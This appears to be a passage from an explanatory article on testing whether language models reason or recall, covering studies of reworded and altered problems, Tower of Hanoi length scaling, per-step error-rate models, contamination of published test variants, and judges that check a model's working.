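| New names and numbers | Farid has 31 pencils and gives away 12 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. How many does he have left? | The model recalls a stored answer | It may subtract every number from the largest one, which still works |
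| An irrelevant fact | Three of the rolls had poppy seeds | The model uses every number it finds | It may have learned to ignore details like this one without a general method |

Changing the numbers in a problem tests for recall better than changing the wording, because it makes a memorized answer wrong. If a model says that Farid has 8 pencils left, it may well be recalling the answer to the original problem about rolls.

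*The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, an essay from October 2024, describes an experiment that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Both models did much better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 12, although the method is the same. According to the essay, this is probably because the training data contains many more examples of the 13-place shift, which people use online to hide spoilers.

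### Thirteen models on reworded questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested new wordings of 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, 989 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 152 competition problems from MATH-500. The 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, two small Llama 3 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3. Stronger models now exist, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

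GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "sound more formal". The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 Mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same information, and another model checked that each implied the other. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

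Average accuracy usually moved by no more than about five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions were less stable. The researchers compared the result for each original question with the most common result across its wordings. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, the two differed on 23% of the MATH-500 problems and more than 47% of the GSM8K problems. Its MATH-500 score still fell by only 4.7 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. For GPT-4.1, the two results differed on 5% of the MATH-500 problems and 15% of the GSM8K problems.

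Some of the instability has little to do with correctness, because the researchers counted declining to answer as a third possible result on the two factual sets. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but got only 2.4% right under any wording, so it was nearly always switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues also define an upper and a lower limit on accuracy. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording, and all-variants accuracy is the share it answers correctly under every wording. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76% on the original questions, 86% in the best case and 59% across all variants. The paper gives conflicting all-variants figures for the mathematical sets, such as 70% and 87% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, so the gap between the two limits is less certain there.

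They interpret best-case accuracy as knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to an open question. This is the existence reading with one try per wording, so it has the same weakness when a question has only a few plausible answers.

They also asked seven models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering, and six of them got more right. But GPT-3.5 mostly just attempted questions it would otherwise have declined. Its correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence that paraphrasing helped, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

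### Slips that look like sensitivity to wording

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem under each of six wordings, and its errors are independent. Over many such problems, it will get all six wordings right 74% of the time (0.95^6) and at least one right almost always, so its all-variants accuracy will be about 26 points below its best-case accuracy. That gap is about as large as GPT-4.1's on TruthfulQA, even though the wording has no effect in this example. With 12 wordings, all-variants accuracy would drop to 54%, so gaps aren't directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of variants.

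Faghih and colleagues used fixed decoding, which removes random sampling, so that any variation would come from the model. If two wordings then lead to different answers, the cause is the change in wording, unless it is numerical rounding. But a different answer doesn't show that either wording is harder for the model.

Imagine a program that solves the problem correctly, then uses the exact text of the question to calculate a number from 1 to 20, and gives a wrong answer if the number is 1. It always treats the same wording the same way, but it fails on about 5% of wordings, with no pattern a person could recognise, and adding a comma could turn a failure into a success. A language model may behave similarly when two tokens are nearly tied. A small change in the text can determine which token the model picks, and with fixed decoding it repeats the same mistake whenever the wording is the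 same.

If a model consistently fails on one wording of a problem, that suggests it relies on recall or a shortcut, rather than that it can reason but sometimes slips. To distinguish consistent failure from occasional slips, a tester has to run each wording many times with random sampling.

The contrast is like the one between models S and T, but across wordings of one problem instead of separate problems. Suppose one model has a 5/6 chance of success under each of six wordings, while a second always succeeds under five of them and always fails under the sixth. With 30 runs per wording, the first will usually get between 21 and 29 right on each, while the second will get 30 right on five wordings and none on the sixth.

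The same distinction can be expressed as a formula. If p_i is the success rate under wording i, and p̄ is the average over all wordings, then the variance of a single run on a randomly chosen wording is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

The first term on the right is variation within a wording, and the second is variation between wordings. The total is 0.139 for both models, but all of it is within wordings for the first model and between wordings for the second. Even if the true rates are equal, chance adds about p(1 − p)/n to the variance between the observed rates, where n is the number of runs per wording. The tester should subtract an estimate of this before concluding that wording matters. In the example, 30 runs per wording reduce the chance variance to 0.005.

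### The Alice problem

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) ran each variant often enough to make this distinction. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. It is five in the version where she has four sisters and one brother, and two in the version where she has one sister and four brothers.

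GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. Its success rate was close to zero on the first of these versions and close to 100% on the second, and prompting it to think carefully hardly changed this. Its average over all four versions was 48%. If its success rate had been 48% on every version, 60 runs would usually have given a result between 35% and 61%. Slips can't explain the difference, so most of the variation was between versions.

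The two versions are the same sentence with "brother" and "sister" swapped. A model that answered "two" to both, perhaps by adding one to the last number mentioned, would produce the same pattern. This is only a guess about how GPT-4 reached its answers, but the researchers found that the most common answers to the difficult versions were wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

They also asked the models easier questions about the same kind of family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, so the models could evidently read the sentence, recognise Alice as a girl and add one. The original also requires seeing the family from the brother's position.

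GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models stayed below 40% and several never got a right answer. The paper says that the results don't show a complete absence of reasoning, although its subtitle includes the phrase "Complete Reasoning Breakdown". When the larger models got the right answer, their working was usually correct too.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that reason at length before answering. In a new version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its success rate still varied widely depending on the numbers in the problem. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning got 0.3%, despite scoring 94% on MATH-500. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the newer versions, with only small differences between variants.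 The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the results don't show how the best models of 2026 would do. The researchers acknowledge that four or six variations per problem were too few.

### New numbers and irrelevant facts in school arithmetic

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, became the best-known test of the other two kinds of change. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used each to generate 50 versions with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* notes that the drop was minimal for the best models, such as GPT-4o. In another test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't needed cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that language models have significant limitations in "genuine mathematical reasoning".

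The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part with 20 of the models and accounted for the 50 versions of a problem not being independent. Only eight models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. The others may still have got slightly worse, since a comparison with only 100 original problems can easily miss a small drop.

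The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, although the original paper had said their range didn't increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues took this into account, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, stopped doing worse on the new versions when it wrote a short program to do the sums, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For two others, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

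All 25 models got worse, but this is weaker evidence that the drop was real than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems were a little easier than the new versions, perhaps because the numbers were smaller, every model would tend to do worse on the new versions, including one that reasons.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems but altered them differently. An AI model reworded the problems or added irrelevant sentences while keeping the original numbers, and automatic checks removed versions that seemed to change the meaning. The scores for altered problems give more weight to those that changed most.

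| Model | Original problems | Reworded | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 69% | 73% |

Adding irrelevant sentences to the problems barely lowered the scores of the two strongest models, both from 2025. Only GPT-4o mini did much worse. Phi-4-mini didn't get worse, even though it scored lower than GPT-4o mini on the original problems.

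*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate, and wrote more before answering, as irrelevant material became more similar to the question. Longer distractions didn't make them write more, so they probably wrote more because they treated the similar material as useful. A tester who adds only obviously unrelated sentences may therefore miss this weakness.

### Whether the altered problem is still the same

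One objection to all these tests is that the altered problem may be harder or mean something different. The larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* are one example, and Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases are probably another. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic checks on nearly 8% of the pairs. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of problems on which a model's usual result differed from its original result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but barely changed for the weakest models. Flawed paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the strong models' apparent sensitivity on GSM8K, but little of the weak models'.

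Irrelevant facts can be ambiguous too. Poppy seeds clearly don't affect how many rolls are left, but if three of the rolls were burnt, a sensible reader might assume the baker threw them away. School problems also rarely include numbers that the student doesn't need, so a model that uses every number may be following a reasonable convention. A tester can check for ambiguity by asking a few people to solve the altered problems, then discard any that they interpret differently.

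*The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* describes two further objections to *GSM-Symbolic*. The first is that a better prompt would fix the failures. The essay replies that when models did well on the original problems without special prompts, many people accepted this as proof of reasoning and didn't ask for harder tests. The second objection is that the changes would also cause people to make mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't tested any people, but the essay expects that many would be affected and could overcome this by thinking carefully.

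Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did test people. They made a different kind of change, keeping a problem's appearance but altering what it required. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. A model that relies on the riddle's appearance will still talk about the horse.

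Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 30 such pairs ten times each. They got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones. The 100 people got 51% of the real riddles right and 81% of the altered ones. People also make mistakes, but mostly on the real riddles, which need a trick, so human fallibility doesn't explain the models' errors.

The test is somewhat ambiguous, because asking how something is possible suggests a trick and some altered riddles had a valid inventive answer. The researchers accepted such answers in their main analysis. They ran all the models without extended thinking, so a model that works through the problem first might do better, though Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% across both kinds of riddle even without it.

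Golsefid found that models had a similar weakness on arithmetic problems with an impossible premise. Three of the four models, including o4-mini, identified the impossibility only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated a number. The instruction to give a numerical answer may have made them less likely to point out the impossibility. But it can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions they nearly always identified problems that left out essential information.

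### Variants that models have already seen

Once researchers publish a set of variants, companies may include it in their training data, deliberately or not. A later model can then do well by recalling the answers, so its score no longer shows whether it could solve a new variant.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that this happened with the Alice problem, which they released in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in June and solved it nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related problem with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. To see whether training on the original problem could produce this pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The model's success rate rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, and it did well on the version with Bob. It still did badly on the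 problem with both.

The experiment shows that leaked examples could have caused Claude's results, but not that they did. The two releases were only about a month apart, which left little time for the problem to enter the training data. The unpublished problem may also have been harder for some other reason.

A more direct check is whether a model can recite the problem. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. These opposite effects are good evidence that memory was affecting the answers.

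A drop after rewording is weaker evidence of memorisation. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often failed the original question and then solved a paraphrase, which memorising the original wording wouldn't explain. But average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 models, by 3 to 6 points. If this were mainly because they had memorised the original wording, they should fail most paraphrases of a memorised problem, and the majority result should become wrong too. For GPT-4.1, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points but majority accuracy by only 0.4, which fits scattered mistakes and a few flawed paraphrases better than memorisation.

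To keep variants out of the training data, a tester can write them after the model's release and publish them only after the test. Changing only names and numbers isn't enough, because the retrained Llama model passed that kind of test but failed when the problem described the family differently. The tester should also write several new templates that need the same method, such as one about friends or colleagues instead of siblings, and run every variant many times.

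## Making the problem longer

If a model knows a method but applies it inconsistently, it should do worse on longer problems, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. We can estimate how much worse from its error rate per step. A 2024 LessWrong post, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, cites an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that an AI with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a task that needs 15 correct steps. If the failures are independent, it completes such a task 0.95^15, or 46%, of the time. Someone who saw only the final results might conclude that it can't do the task, although it gets 95% of the steps right.

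In general, if each step fails with probability e, the failures are independent and nothing repairs a mistake, the probability of getting n steps right is

(1 − e)^n.

This is the same arithmetic as pass^k, with steps in place of runs. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so a language model that completes 46% of 15-step problems should complete about 21% of 30-step problems. If it completes almost none of them, or close to 46%, the constant-slip model is wrong.

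If e is the error rate per step, the success rate falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can hide progress. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a one-step test, but it lets the model complete about ten times as many steps before its success rate falls to 50%.

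### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With d disks, the shortest solution takes 2^d − 1 moves, and a simple rule gives each one.

| Disks | Moves | Success at one error per 1,000 moves | Success at one error per 100 moves |
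|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically zero |

A player who knows the method perfectly but makes one error per 1,000 moves solves 88% of 7-disk puzzles and under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. A steep fall in success can therefore come from a constant error rate, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. For the same reason, halving the error rate lets the player handle only one more disk with the same success rate.

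A constant error rate per move limits how steeply success can fall, though. For success to drop from 90% to 10%, the number of moves has to grow about 22-fold, which takes four or five extra disks.

### Signs of a faulty method

A tester can check whether the error rate is constant by recording the first wrong move in each run. With one error per 100 moves, about 39% of runs should go wrong within the first 50 moves, whether the puzzle has 8 disks or 12. If more runs of the larger puzzle go wrong that early, the error rate rises with puzzle length, and the model may have a method that works only on small puzzles.

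Repeating the same wrong move at the same point in run after run is also a bad sign. A tester can check for this by asking the model for each move three times and taking the majority answer. If errors are independent and occur once per 1,000 moves, at most about three majority answers in a million will be wrong, and the success rate on 12 disks will rise from 1.7% to about 99%. Voting won't help with a move that the model nearly always gets wrong.

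Failure on short problems is the simplest sign that a model's errors are more than occasional slips. A model that fails a third of three-disk puzzles gets more than 5% of its moves wrong.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). It used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

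The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, all of which write out long reasoning before they answer. They ran each puzzle size 25 times and checked every move with a program. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the models neared the collapse, they also started writing less reasoning, although most were far below their output limits.

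Even with the algorithm in the prompt, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. But slips at a constant rate would produce the same result, because a player who already knows the method and slips while carrying it out gains nothing from reading it again. The Checker Jumping test is even weaker evidence, because the supplied algorithm was a general search that tries possible moves until something works, and it didn't tell the model which move to make.

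The positions of the first errors are more informative. Claude solved nearly all five-disk puzzles, but on ten disks its first error typically came around move 100. That suggests one error per 100 to 150 moves, a rate at which it would have solved only 73% to 81% of the five-disk puzzles. With 12 disks, its first error came before move 50. These are rough figures from a few runs, but they suggest that Claude made more errors per move on larger puzzles, which a constant error rate doesn't explain.

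R1's collapse is more consistent with a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and apparently none with nine disks. Nine disks take about twice as many moves, so the expected success rate is 18.2% squared, or 3.3%. At that rate, 25 runs would all fail 43% of the time.

R1 already collapsed at eight disks when run at a temperature of zero. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that random sampling isn't the main cause of the failures. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out slips, because a model can make scattered errors without random sampling.

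### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the experiment had measured how much the models could write. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token answer can fit the solution for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list of moves at every step of their working, but revised this after readers pointed out that they don't.

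The revised limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, as Lawsen concedes. Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first failure usually comes after only 10% to 15% of the solution. That is a good answer if those failures are illegal moves rather than the places where a model stopped writing. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

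Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but they could have recalled it, since it is a standard programming exercise. The result also doesn't show how reliably they could carry out the moves themselves.

Lawsen's other objection was clearly right. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures on them. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and that Claude's first error there came as early as move 4. Such an early failure on a short puzzle is better evidence of a faulty method than anything in the Tower of Hanoi results.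 Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

### Reruns and newer models

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model did well with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when some steps are much harder to find than others.

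Researchers split the Tower of Hanoi solution into short stages and prompted the model separately for each, so that no answer came near the output limit. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. Their result counts against the output limit as an explanation, but not against occasional slips. Eight disks require 255 moves, and the model can make a mistake on each one even when the moves are split into stages, so at a constant error rate per move the success rate stays the same.

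When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. That looks like a failure of planning, since occasional slips would have produced some illegal moves and wouldn't have kept the models going back and forth.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many moves language models had to give, from the first few to many. The researchers supplied a rule for choosing the disk, and they numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but it followed a curve that the researchers had derived by assuming that small random errors accumulate. They see this as evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. The fit supports their view,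 though a curve for overall accuracy can't show what went wrong at any particular move.

In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed them on a peculiarity in how older models had been trained, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so he doesn't seem to have been describing a completed rerun. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results don't show whether he is right about later models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta that newer models have pushed the limit further, but unevenly.

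A rerun could distinguish these views if it included large enough puzzles. If a model collapses at 11 disks instead of 8, its error rate has fallen to about an eighth. That is a big improvement, but the model still has a limit.

### Measuring each step

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. It answered without writing out its working.

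The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A constant error rate would have kept this score steady, but it fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though the largest models hardly declined. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so the errors weren't independent.

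Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into one prompt and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate is constant, it makes about one error per 10,000 additions. This gives Bubeck's statement some indirect support, although a model can add numbers in any order but has to make Tower of Hanoi moves in sequence.

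Sinha and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their task supports this, because the models had the whole plan and could do each step. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a model can have a method and still be too unreliable for a user to depend on.

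*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Each step was a small sum that used the result of the previous one, and each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 problems eight times at both lengths. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the problem ended there, but in 72% when 24 more steps followed. In a second experiment, 1.8% of the short runs that were still correct after step 18 went wrong in the next six steps, compared with 13.4% of the long runs.

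Zhao found that most of this rise in the error rate, which might suggest a faulty method, came from the longer lists of numbers in the long version. Lengthening the lists lowered accuracy even when the model had to do only 24 steps. Longer lists also explained about half of a similar drop in accuracy in a second model, gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to about the level of the short version. A tester who finds more errors late in a task can also give the model a correct intermediate result and set the rest as a new problem. If the model's accuracy recovers, it had a usable method for those steps.

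The kind of error the model makes also matters. *LEAD* (2026) had o4-mini attempt each step of two of Apple's puzzles 25 or 50 times. Its errors on the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong choices of move, while those on Checker Jumping were mostly mistakes in carrying out the move. The paper links the execution mistakes to transformers' known difficulty with copying long rows of identical symbols. That difficulty has little to do with strategy, so the Tower of Hanoi errors are better evidence of a problem with reasoning.

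### Half-lives for agents

Tasks such as fixing a program don't divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure their length by how long a person takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-slip model to results that the research organisation METR had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life.

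Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

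In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the success rate at length t is exp(−(t/s)^k) and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a k of 0.6 predicts 35% success on two-hour tasks and 74% on 15-minute tasks, while a constant rate predicts 25% and 84%.

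Zhao points out that such a curve can't show that the failure rate falls within a task, because the long and short tasks are different tasks. An agent with a constant error rate of 1% per step on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half would complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks. If it had the same error rate on every task and still completed 63% of the ten-step ones, it would complete only 39% of the 20-step ones, so the agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on. But its error rate never changes within a task, and most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

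Tests that lengthen one kind of task are less exposed to this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models and 10,664 runs, and compared three curves for each combination of model and task. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, accuracy held up until a certain length and then dropped, as expected if a method works only up to some size. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a tester has to check it for each model and task.

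### Mistakes that the model corrects

The formula (1 − e)^n holds only if a single mistake ruins the whole attempt. A mistake does ruin a finished list of Tower of Hanoi moves, but a model can notice and correct one while working out the list, and an agent can often undo its actions. If a model makes one error per 1,000 moves but catches and repairs 90% of them, one error per 10,000 moves remains, and its success rate on 12 disks rises from 1.7% to 66%.

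Self-correction also breaks the independence assumption, because whether an early step ends up correct depends on what the model does later. If the success rate falls more slowly than the formula predicts, the model may be good at checking its work rather than unlikely to make mistakes.

Designers can also build correction into the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies a system called MAKER to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves. A system needs an error rate no higher than about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake. Because correction is part of the system, a success at that length is evidence of the whole system's reliability and doesn't show how often the model itself makes mistakes.

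A tester should therefore decide in advance whether to test the model alone or the whole system, and whether a mistake that the model corrects counts as a failure. Recording both the first error and the final result lets the tester estimate how often the model makes a mistake and how often it recovers from one.

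## Checking whether a right answer came from sound working

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so the pupil would get full marks on a test of these four fractions. But the same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who sees only the answers would have to set more fractions to discover the mistake, but could spot it immediately from the working.

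A right answer may be luck, because a guess or a faulty method can produce the same answer as sound working. This is most likely on hard problems. Suppose a language model works out a problem properly in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, with a 1% chance of guessing right. Only about one in 400 of its right answers is a guess. If it works out a harder problem properly in just 1% of runs, with the same chance of guessing right in the rest, about half of its right answers are guesses.

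Most current models write out their working, which gives a tester more evidence than the answer alone. The tester can grade the steps, check whether the model needs them to reach its answer, or examine the computation inside the model.

### Grading the steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@k. A run counts as a success only if its answer is right and a second model, the judge, approves its working. If a tester runs a problem n times and d of the runs meet both conditions, the estimate is

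1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

which is the usual estimate of pass@k with d in place of the number of right answers. Suppose four of ten runs have the right answer, but only one of the four has sound working. With k = 5, pass@k is 98% and CoT-Pass@k is 50%.

Wen and colleagues investigated why a model trained with reinforcement learning often seems to do worse than the original when both get very many tries. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version other researchers had trained this way. The original caught up on pass@k as k grew, but on CoT-Pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even at 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues also read many of the original's solutions and found that it often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had no advantage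 on a set with many physics problems.

Training of this kind rewards only the final answer, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the working. Suppose 10% of a model's runs have sound working and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest have flawed working and reach it 10% of the time. Then 9% of all runs are right with sound working, and another 9% are right with flawed working. Training reinforces both groups, but that covers 90% of the sound runs and only 10% of the flawed ones, so sound working becomes more common. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified form of training, which holds only if sound working leads to the right answer more often than flawed working does. The improvement is slow, though. When they repeated the training, the model eventually got nearly all the easier training problems right, but the judge still found flaws in a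 substantial share of the solutions.

These results all depend on the judge, which was a fairly small model. It checked each solution several times, and the trained model scored well even when solutions had to pass every check. The researchers reviewed some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, but they acknowledge that relying on a model as judge is a key limitation.

### Planting errors to test the judge

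In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested such judges on solutions in which they had planted errors. They started with 720 solutions with right answers, which two small Qwen3.5 models had written to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four altered versions of each, for a total of 3,600 solutions including the originals. Three models, including the judge that Wen and colleagues had used, judged every solution three times, and the majority verdict counted.

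| Version of the solution | Approved by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Approved by Qwen3.6 | Approved by the original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle, right answer kept | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted, right answer kept | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Final answer changed, working untouched | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed to the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

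Changing a number in the working had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. Changing only the final answer had a large effect on the verdicts of the two bigger judges. But those two approved more solutions when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the working, even though these solutions contained more errors. They seem to have checked mainly whether the working agreed with the answer. The original judge approved most of the wrong answers, whether or not the wrong number also appeared in the working.

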